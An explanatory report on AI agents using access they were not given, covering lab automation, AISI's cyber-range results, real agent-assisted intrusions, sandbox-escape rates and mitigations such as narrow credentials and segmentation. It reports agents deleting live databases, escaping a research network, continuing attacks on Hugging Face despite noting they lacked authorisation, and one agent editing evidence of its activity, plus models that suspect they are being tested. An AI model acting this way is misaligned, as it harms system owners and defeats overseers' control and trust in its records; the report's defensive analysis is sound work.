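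In *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks*, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, told laboratories to install a patch immediately. According to SecurityWeek, the FDA warned that an attack could make diagnostic instruments give wrong results or none, but it knew of no actual attacks. CISA advised laboratories to keep the machines off the internet and isolate them from business networks. The advisory doesn't show how many machines are still unpatched.

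There is less evidence about shared logins. Wavestone's *Protecting Connected Instruments* reports that many laboratory devices still use default or shared accounts and can't properly check who is logging in. The consultancy gives no figures for how common this is, but the claim is plausible because US government teams and CERT Polska found similar problems with printers and industrial equipment.

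Smith, Hanke and colleagues interviewed 21 people in late 2025, including laboratory operators and security experts. Some said automated laboratory equipment has known weaknesses, and that even well-funded laboratories may never have had outsiders test whether their isolation works. Others said some cloud laboratories have strong security. The interviews were few and anonymous, so they don't show which description is more typical.

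Some laboratories are also much better protected than others. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a 2024 review, cites a report that the newest high-containment laboratories, which handle dangerous organisms, cut their networks off from the public internet.

Smith, Hanke and colleagues recommend that laboratories equipped to work with living organisms, viruses or genetic material list their connected equipment, remove default credentials, install updates and keep equipment off the public internet. They would require the highest-risk laboratories to isolate their automation in separate network zones. They also suggest that hardware should record every procedure in a log that nobody can overwrite, even after taking over the control software. These measures would help whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

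### The risk from incidental access

None of these studies, advisories and news reports describes an AI agent harming or misusing laboratory equipment through incidental access. Most of them didn't involve a search for such a case, so one may exist. For now, the risk is an inference from how agents have behaved on other networks and what researchers have found on laboratory networks.

Agents in other settings have used leftover credentials, searched for routes around restrictions and recognised industrial systems without being told to look for them. Some laboratory instruments have weak logins or outdated software. If an agent's computer can connect to one of them, the agent might be able to operate it without passing any of the checks on its intended route. An agent assigned only to write reports could also have this access if it runs on the same network as the instruments.

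How likely this is depends on the laboratory. In a well-segmented one, the agent's computer could contact only the service that accepts its requests, so even an agent that explored the network or misbehaved would find nothing else to operate. The Toronto system has roughly this design, since the laboratory's server can reach the instrument's computer only through one service.

### What staff and supplies prevent

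Laboratory staff can reasonably object to the more alarming versions of this risk that software can't do much without people and materials. At Ginkgo, people had to prepare and load everything GPT-5 used, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving the procedures and handling ingredients required human oversight. An agent that took over a robot could use only what people had already placed within the robot's reach.

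Deliberate misuse would also be difficult, according to the operators and biosecurity experts whom Smith, Hanke and colleagues interviewed. Setting up a new procedure in an automated laboratory still takes a lot of work and practical skill, and staff would probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment. Most interviewees thought that current automated laboratories could not produce dangerous organisms without extensive work by people on site. The researchers agree that the risk appears low at most current laboratories, though nobody has formally tested what these laboratories could make.

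This is a strong reply to the idea that an agent could secretly use a laboratory to make something new and dangerous, but a weaker one to concerns about ordinary damage. An agent doesn't need new supplies or a new procedure to break a machine, ruin samples already loaded or change stored results. Staff may also not notice a wrong result, because it can look much like a right one.

Human oversight may also weaken as laboratories automate more of their work. Smith, Hanke and colleagues doubt that staff will be able to watch experiments as closely when there are more of them and fewer manual steps. Even at Ginkgo, where people handled the supplies for every plate, technicians reportedly noticed a faulty design and ran it anyway.

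## How far models get in tests on simulated networks

Some tests measure how far a model can get through a network when told to attack it, while others measure how often a model uses access nobody gave it while doing another task. An attacker who runs an agent has already decided to break in, so the danger depends on the agent's ability. A company that gives an agent ordinary work also needs to know how likely the agent is to use access it wasn't given.

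### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI uses its cyber ranges to measure how well models can attack a network. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

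In both ranges, the attacker is already inside the network when the test begins, so the results show how far a model can spread but not how it would get in.

AISI limits how many text tokens a model may process in one run. These are the word-sized pieces of text that language models work with, and are unrelated to the tokens that grant access. The limit for The Last Ones is up to 100 million text tokens. The best models were still making progress when they reached it, so the results depend partly on how much the tester is willing to spend.

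AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

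A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though Digital Watch's earlier *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 averaged about 22 steps.

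Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so luck may explain part of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

Success in a long attack also depends heavily on reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts. At 98.4%, it would finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the arithmetic helps explain how a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase the number of attacks it completes.

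The Cooling Tower result also goes further than the Monterrey case, where the attacker never got past the gateway's login page. It shows that a model can carry an attack through a simulated industrial network without human help, although that network was small and undefended.

### Zero Energy: a network with no planted route

The Last Ones contains weaknesses planted for the model to find. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in.

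Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The company's Windows accounts and machines are split into three groups, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, and security software runs on the machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for any of the groups, and their goal was to gain administrator control of the research group.

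| Range | Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
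| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

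The jump from no successes to only successes probably makes the difference between the models look larger than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that average success on a set of multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also tested both models on real software and hardware, and neither solved any of the hardest challenges.

A model that fails Zero Energy can still cause harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, yet agents running on that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents helped them, and they used credentials that people had left exposed.

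Zero Energy also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The results therefore can't show how much a working outer boundary would have slowed the models. Specialists had spent five months designing, building and securing this network, so the error also shows how easily an unintended connection can survive.

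### What the simulations leave out

The most important thing missing from these simulated networks is active defenders. Nobody monitors The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, so a model can set off alarms without consequence and keep trying new approaches until its budget runs out. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone who disconnects the machine or revokes the credential. Success rates on unmonitored networks therefore probably overstate what the same model would achieve against a well-defended one, but nobody knows by how much. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

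Zero Energy was partly defended, because its security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the alerts. A security team that was reading the alerts would have a reasonable chance to intervene within fifteen hours. Real organisations often miss that chance, as Target did in 2013.

Several other features made Zero Energy easier. Its systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so its ordinary customers should not expect the same results.

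Real networks can also be easier to attack than Zero Energy, which had no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a working company. Users and old systems are common sources of leftover credentials and forgotten connections, the kinds of access that helped intruders at Klue and Colonial Pipeline. Zero Energy also lacked the cloud services that most organisations now use to manage logins, so it is hard to say how the models would do on a more typical network. AISI adds that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

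### Attacks on real networks

Reports of actual attacks cover networks with the defenders and clutter that simulations lack. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) described an intrusion into an unnamed company that took less than ten hours, and estimated that people would normally have needed around two weeks. They work for Unit 42, a team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

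The attacker's aim was extortion. A person set the goals and AI agents carried out the steps. After the attacker got in through a public web service, agents found tokens and service passwords in the company's code. These were in effect shared credentials, because anyone able to read the code could have used them.

The tokens gave access to the company's secrets store, which held its main administrator credentials. Agents then took keys to its cloud accounts and used its own AI services to continue the attack. They also tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure its cloud systems, but rules against unapproved code changes stopped them. Those rules were the only defence known to have held, according to *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of Unit 42's report.

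Cruz and colleagues found calls to several AI agents running in parallel, files passing information between agents, and scripts that they were highly confident an AI had written. Cornelißen is therefore too harsh in objecting that the only evidence for AI is what the attacker said during negotiations. The objection does apply to the claim that the attacker used frontier models (the most capable ones), since Unit 42 doesn't name any. Cornelißen also points out that Unit 42 gives no times for the individual steps, so outsiders can't check the ten-hour figure. The company corrected its report a day later to say that this was not a ransomware attack, though several news sites kept "ransomware" in their headlines.

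Unit 42 published two more reports in November. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026) covers attackers who used Cairn, a freely available program for running AI agents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the second report's figures, which cover more than ten campaigns between July and September. In one, an agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or about one every ten seconds. Another lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

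In each of those campaigns, attackers first got into a vulnerable web application and then handed the attack over to an agent. The model in The Last Ones also starts from a foothold, which suggests that AISI chose a realistic starting point.

A success rate can't be calculated from these reports, because Unit 42 chooses which cases to publish and nobody knows how many similar attacks failed or went unnoticed. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial reason to emphasise fast attacks by AI. But the NCSC, a government body, sees a similar trend. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, and that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In the NCSC's view, AI leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect basic security.

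Real attackers therefore seemed to be doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, whereas the models in Zero Energy also devised new techniques. One possible reason is that many attackers use cheaper models. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", whose weights anyone can download. AISI's tests in 2025 found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. If the gap doesn't widen, attackers could have downloadable models as capable as those in Zero Energy within a year. A developer can't reliably enforce safeguards on a model that runs on an attacker's computers, so tests with safeguards off are more realistic for these models.

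### How often models use access they were not given

A model's ability is a poor guide to how it will behave when its owner has assigned it ordinary work. Anthropic published a test in November 2026 that comes closer to this situation. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Its new model, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

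The fall from 39% is large, and the difference between the two newer models is too small to matter. But a rate of about 3% could still be a problem for a company that runs many agents. If an agent did 50 independent tasks with the same opportunity in each, it would have about a 79% chance of using outside access at least once. The real chance should be lower, because ordinary tasks probably offer such opportunities less often than scenarios designed to provide them. The test also doesn't cover the simpler problem of an agent choosing a tool with more privilege than the task needs, which doesn't require escaping a sandbox.

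A model that scores 0% for a behaviour in one set of scenarios may still show it in another. In Anthropic's earlier simulation of technical work that a model could not finish inside its sandbox, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave. But Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the same model exploit a weakness in a sandbox and read files outside it, which the company rated as low severity.

### When a model suspects a test

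Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a separate AISI test in which an early version of the model considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

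A model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the sandbox results in either direction. A model that thinks researchers are watching may leave an exposed credential alone even though it would use the same credential in real work, in which case 3.1% is too low. But a model may also take more liberties because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 may have done with its malicious package, and the rate in a test could then be too high.

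Researchers would normally look for such an effect by comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. If the model raises the possibility almost every time, there are hardly any runs of the second kind to compare. But a model can raise the possibility without believing it, so the 96% doesn't mean that the model was convinced.

Opus 5.5 voiced less suspicion of being tested than Mythos 5.2, but their rates were almost equal. If suspicion were the main reason for the low rate, Mythos 5.2 should have done clearly better than Opus 5.5. Better training may therefore explain much of the improvement over Mythos 5. The evidence is only indirect, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

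A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in AISI's ranges, where it has instructions to attack and doesn't have to choose between completing its task and respecting somebody else's property. It could still fail on purpose to hide its ability, but a model that completes every run of Zero Energy has clearly not done that.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by starting from real events, as Anthropic did when it replayed key moments from its own incidents. Replays show how a model behaves at such a moment, but not how often ordinary work would lead it there. Records of real use could show that, if the monitoring is good enough. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions, but an earlier monitor missed almost all of Mythos 5's actions during its real attack.

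## What the cases share, where they differ and which limits would have stopped them

In nearly every incident, somebody had granted or left open the access that led to the harm. The main cases compare as follows:

| Incident | Task | Incidental access | Who shared it | What was within reach | Who acted | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | A contractor's billing and project work | An unknown route from the contractor's login to the tills | The contractor's staff and, after the theft, the intruders | Tills and about 40 million payment cards | Outsiders | Removal of the malware after a government warning |
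| Maersk, 2017 | Bookkeeping | A poorly segmented network and reusable administrator logins | Much of the company | About 49,000 PCs and servers | A self-spreading program | Nothing, though a power cut spared one vital server |
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | Live data during a freeze on changes | Not reported | A live company database | Agent | Nothing before the deletion |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Chatting with website visitors | Probably, permission to export all support records | One store held the tokens of all customers | Records at hundreds of organisations | Outsiders | Revocation of the tokens, after the last known theft |
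| Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Linking a grid operator to its sites | A mobile network open between unrelated sites | Devices at many companies | A steam turbine and a water treatment system | Outsider | No barrier; staff restored the plant |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Searching an office network for an attacker | The login page of an industrial gateway | Users of the office network | Only the login page | Attacker with an agent | A password |
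| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine job on test software | A token for the whole hosting account | Nobody else, as far as is known | A live database and its backups | Agent | Nothing, though the host had other copies |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hacking exercises | A package server with a route to the internet | Many agents | Hugging Face's production systems and private code | Agents | Many runs ended for an unknown reason; Hugging Face cut off the rest |
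| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | A hacking exercise | A route to the internet | Nobody | One outside party's machine | Agent | A used-up token allowance |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A hacking exercise | An open internet connection | Nobody | A real company's database | Agent | In one run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A hacking exercise | Credentials that led to the internet | Nobody | 15 systems and one live database | Agent | A session time limit |
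| Anthropic, internal research model | A hacking exercise | A route to the internet | Nobody | One outside system | Agent | The model stopped by itself |
| AISI, July 2026 | A hacking exercise | The ability to publish code and write to strangers | Agents in separate runs | An open-source project and members of the public | Agents | A maintainer's refusal, then AISI's staff |
| Unnamed company, reported 2026 | Extortion | Tokens and passwords in the company's code | Anyone able to read the code | A secrets store and cloud accounts | Attacker with agents | Rules on code changes blocked backdoors, but nothing else is known to have held |

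The thefts through Context AI and Klue in 2026 followed much the same pattern as Drift.

### What recurs and what differs

Most cases involved a working credential that somebody stole, found or guessed, and the task rarely needed the access that caused the damage. These cases don't show how common such incidents are, because companies mostly publish the ones that went badly and nobody reports an agent that ignores a leftover token.

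Few barriers stopped the harm in time. In most cases the damage was complete before anyone intervened, or the run ended for an unrelated reason. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and the Drift intruders took Cloudflare's support records in about three minutes. A security team can't count on reacting that fast, so the damage depends heavily on what an agent or intruder can reach in the first few minutes.

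One difference between the cases is whether they depended on exposed credentials or software flaws. The PocketOS agent needed no flaw because its token was valid for the deletion, and the Drift intruders needed none in Salesforce. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get out of the company's research network, and further flaws to get into Hugging Face. An owner can search for exposed credentials and replace them, but can't list flaws that nobody has discovered, so the owner also has to limit what an intruder can find behind the first barrier.

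The cases also differ in intent, which matters because a clear warning may prevent a mistake but won't do much to stop an attacker. Nothing suggests that the PocketOS agent meant to do harm. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authorisation but carried on. At Monterrey, a person wanted the data.

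Concealment matters too, because some safeguards depend on accurate records. Anthropic reports that its agents never tried to hide evidence of their actions or to coordinate with other agents. OpenAI's agents coordinated extensively, and one of AISI's agents edited evidence of its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

### What official and standards bodies ask for

The fullest official advice on agents in general is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the guidance that CISA and its partners released in May. The agencies, from all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to prioritise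 "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

That is sound advice for a cautious organisation, but many companies already ignore the part about low-risk tasks. They let agents write and change live software, which is risky and hard to separate from sensitive systems.

NIST's project on agent identity is at an earlier stage and has so far produced questions and advice rather than requirements. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, offers a summary of those comments and invites more on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

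OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released one for agents in December 2025, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The third risk, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that use leaked credentials to go far beyond their intended scope. Others include tool misuse, cascading failures and "rogue agents", which act on their own or conceal what they do.

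Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as their example of a rogue agent. The label fits because the agent ignored a code freeze, but it could delete live data only because it had permission to, so the incident could also be classed as privilege abuse. Their list of risks is useful for checking that a company has considered each kind, but it doesn't establish what caused a particular incident.

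The security company Aikido highlights the OWASP list's principle of least agency, which means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Unlike least privilege, which limits what an agent can do, least agency limits how much it decides alone. This might have helped in two of Anthropic's incidents. When the agents lost their assigned targets, a rule that they must stop and ask could have kept them from looking for new ones.

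### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A narrow credential permits only the operations that one task needs, and a short-lived one stops working soon after the task should be over. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* describes how software could automatically issue credentials with both properties. The agent asks a broker, a program that hands out credentials, for access for one task. The broker checks the request against the maximum permissions the application may grant and issues a token for that task alone. The token works only with a private key that the agent holds, so a thief needs both. If the work takes longer than expected, the agent can renew the token a limited number of times, but it can't add permissions.

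The Cloud Security Alliance also calculates how long ordinary tokens stay valid after a task ends. In its example, 100 agents each complete 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, using a 15-minute token for each task. Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, which adds up to about 21,700 hours a day across all tokens. The example is slightly off, because an agent can complete only 720 two-minute tasks in a row in a day. But even 720 tasks per agent would leave 15,600 hours a day in which a stolen token could still work.

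This limit would have worked best at PocketOS. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted the database, and one that expired once the domain work was over would have stopped working before the agent found it.

The Drift theft would have been harder to stop. Customers expected the connection to last for months, so Salesloft had to store a long-lived credential. The export at Cloudflare was also so quick that the intruders could have finished it with a token that lasted five minutes. Narrower permissions would have reduced what they could copy. Tying each token to a private key, which NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends as a defence against many kinds of token theft, would have made the copied tokens useless on their own. But the intruders were already inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found the keys there too.

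At Hugging Face, a narrow credential limited one agent, but another agent used a broader credential to reach several clusters. Credential expiry was less of an obstacle on OpenAI's package server because, according to OpenAI, the key material that agents recovered on July 19 let them make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them.

Narrow credentials would have done little to stop the Replit agent, which needed a database to do its job, or the AISI agents, which opened their own accounts.

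Long-lived credentials are still common. GitGuardian reports that 60.4% of identities in its 2026 study held long-lived secrets, and that 64% of the valid secrets it first found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company sells tools for finding exposed credentials, so it benefits from high figures, and neither figure is specific to AI agents. They still suggest that an agent searching for a way past a login error will often find a credential that works.

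### A separate identity for each agent

A separate identity lets an administrator trace and cut off one agent without stopping the others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a registry of approved agents. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and systems should refuse any key that isn't in the registry.

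NIST gives similar advice and warns that people often give their own passwords to agents. Like sharing a password, running an agent under its user's account makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the user or the agent took an action.

At OpenAI, giving the agents separate identities would not have stopped them from leaving each other messages, since they kept doing it after the company withdrew their shared login.

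Regularly comparing accounts with an identity registry might have helped OpenAI notice the problem earlier, though, provided the agents couldn't edit the registry. During the cleanup on July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Separate identities would have prevented very little in the other cases. Anthropic's agents each worked alone, and PocketOS's agent was the only known user of its token. Drift's customers already had separate tokens, but anyone who held one could use it.

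A system can't give agents different permissions if it can't tell them apart. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* goes too far, though, in saying that true least privilege is impossible if an agent has no distinct identity, since a hundred agents could safely share a login that only lets them read software packages. PointGuard AI also describes a manager agent that passes its full access to a worker agent with a narrow job. Giving the worker its own identity doesn't fix that unless somebody also reduces its permissions.

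### Segmentation and approved destinations

Segmentation can hold back even an intruder with valid credentials. It would have helped most at Maersk and at the Polish heat plant. It would probably have protected Target's tills too.

At Hugging Face, segmentation protected the private code only until agents found a credential for the company's VPN. It failed because the agents could reach that credential from machines they had already taken over. GitGuardian recommends segmenting a network so that one worker's credentials can't be used to reach production clusters, which would have addressed this problem directly.

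Network segmentation would have made no difference at PocketOS, because the database was at a hosting company and the token worked over the internet. It would not have protected Drift's customers either, for the same reason.

An approved list names the destinations a machine may contact and blocks outbound access to all others. Anthropic's four incidents are the best argument for using one. If the list had contained only the machines in the exercise, and those machines had also been cut off from outside networks, none of the seven runs could have reached a system outside the exercise.

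A list of allowed sites would have done less to contain AISI's agents, because it would probably have included GitHub. At PocketOS, the list would probably have included the hosting company, since the agent was working on software that ran there. If so, neither list would have blocked the harmful requests.

After its agents got out through the package server, OpenAI began restricting its research machines to a small set of approved destinations. It counts shared services, cloud systems and private links as possible ways around the list. This is the right way to check such a list, because an approved destination can be harmless itself and still give agents a route to destinations that aren't on the list.

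Network limits can also fail without anyone noticing, as they did in Anthropic's tests and in AISI's Zero Energy range. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It plans to have its models repeatedly attack its research systems to check that the limits still work.

### Confirmation and backups

Credentials and network barriers reduce what an agent can do. Confirmation and backups reduce the damage from what it can still do.

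The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person approve actions for which a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person has reviewed them.

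A confirmation step could have saved PocketOS's database, especially if the hosting company had required one for every deletion request. Approval in a coding tool depends on the user's settings. At Replit, the user had told the agent to wait for human approval, but nothing enforced the instruction.

Data theft is harder to catch this way. Copying a record leaves the original in place, so a system may not treat copying as irreversible, even though nobody can take the copy back. A rule that covered only deletions would have missed Drift and most of the harm at Hugging Face. A rule that also covered large exports might have caught Drift, unless the intruders could use the stolen access to approve the request themselves.

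The registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. Requiring approval before an agent publishes anything would have prevented this and caught much of what AISI's agents did on GitHub.

Backups are the simplest protection against deletion, as long as the agent's credentials can't delete them too. PocketOS had no recent backup of this kind, and Maersk had none for its domain controllers.

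Backups cannot undo data theft, so this limit would not have helped the customers of Target or Drift. Backups also have limited value for physical equipment. At the Polish heat plant, they shortened the outage but could not have repaired a damaged turbine.

### Whether useful agents can live with these limits

Companies often want agents because nobody has to plan every step for them, so tight limits could remove much of their value. When an agent investigates an unfamiliar fault, it may not be clear which systems it needs until it has started. NIST asks in its concept paper how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

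Asking a person for approval each time may not be a reliable limit, because people who are asked too often get used to clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals flood someone with login requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop. The approval rates for Anthropic's coding agent support this worry.

NIST also warns that an agent that can ask its user for more information can ask for a password and then act as that user.

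The objection is right about some tasks but weak in most of these cases. PocketOS's agent didn't need to delete storage, Anthropic's agents didn't need the internet, and Drift probably didn't need to export every support case. Removing that access would have barely affected their work. The objection is stronger for Replit and AISI, whose agents needed some version of the access they misused, though a test database might have been enough for Replit's agent and a download-only connection for AISI's.

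An agent that needs wide access over a month doesn't need all of it at once, so a broker can issue permissions for each task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, expanding both as evaluations justify it, and keeping the option to revoke them.

NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a plan instead of every step. People should pay more attention to each request if there are fewer of them. But in Anthropic's study, even testers who had just started a session approved most of the dangerous commands, so people would probably approve many dangerous plans too.

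Limits that don't need anybody's attention are therefore better. A good example is the hosting company's 48-hour delay on deletions, which doesn't stop an agent from doing anything useful.

Limits also have to be convenient. NIST reports broad agreement that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure option is also the easy one. Convenience matters for companies too. PocketOS ended up with a token that had unrestricted permissions partly because that kind was the easiest to create.

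### Access or behaviour

Security companies and AI developers disagree about what mattered most. GitGuardian argues that a new kind of attacker exploited old weaknesses at Hugging Face, and that the depth of the breach depended on how much access the stolen credentials gave. Its first recommendation is to stop giving long-lived access to automated systems that can reach production. This works equally well against a human thief and a model, and it doesn't require anyone to first work out how to control an agent's behaviour.

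OpenAI and Anthropic blame both network access and the models' behaviour. OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages that drew other agents in. The company is changing both its network and its training. Anthropic believes that isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents, but also writes that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

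GitGuardian, OpenAI and Anthropic each have an interest in the answer. GitGuardian sells a remedy for exposed credentials, and OpenAI looks better if the circumstances were rare. Anthropic's position is somewhat more credible because the company changed it against its own interest, first blaming mainly the test setup and later concluding that its models had been reckless.

GitGuardian is largely right that credentials determined how deep the intrusions went, as the contrast between narrow and broad credentials at Hugging Face shows. The Drift case didn't involve any model's behaviour. But GitGuardian acknowledges that the disclosures it relied on don't give the age or intended scope of the stolen credentials. Credentials also don't explain how the agents got out of OpenAI's network, or why about 700 of them joined an attack nobody had asked for.

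Anthropic's reruns are the best evidence that behaviour mattered as well as access. An operator's note prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 every time, although it didn't change what the model could reach.

Some models also stopped on their own, but this gave little protection. Anthropic's internal research model withdrew only after it had broken into an outside system, and Anthropic now thinks even this may have been luck. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part in the attack, but the others continued without it. Narrower permissions would have limited all of these models.

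Both companies had also left out safeguards that might have interrupted the agents. OpenAI tested the automatic reviewer from its coding product on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. According to Anthropic, the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The companies ran these tests themselves, after the incidents. Hacking filters are awkward to use when testing hacking ability, so they can't replace isolation in those tests.

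GitGuardian and the developers disagree partly because GitGuardian is mainly explaining how far the attack spread, while the developers are also explaining why it began. In most of the incidents that agents caused, removing either the access or the bad behaviour would have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause.

The two also affect each other. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent oversteps its task 3% of the time and a barrier fails in 5% of attempts to cross it. If the agent tries only once, harm follows in 0.15% of tasks, or about one in 670. But an agent that oversteps may keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, it has about a 92% chance of getting through, and harm follows in almost 2.8% of tasks, nearly as often as with no barrier.

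OpenAI's agents were persistent in this way and got around the rebuilt package server within about a day. Training a model to give up sooner therefore makes every barrier more effective. A second barrier also helps, but only if the same flaw or credential doesn't open both. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal, on the assumption that any one may fail.

Stopping the agent after its first failed attempt would also deal with persistence, and in the example would bring the risk back down to 0.15%. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to consider live monitoring and ways to interrupt or halt an agent. The halt probably has to be automatic, or at least the default, because people may let a test continue despite a warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June.
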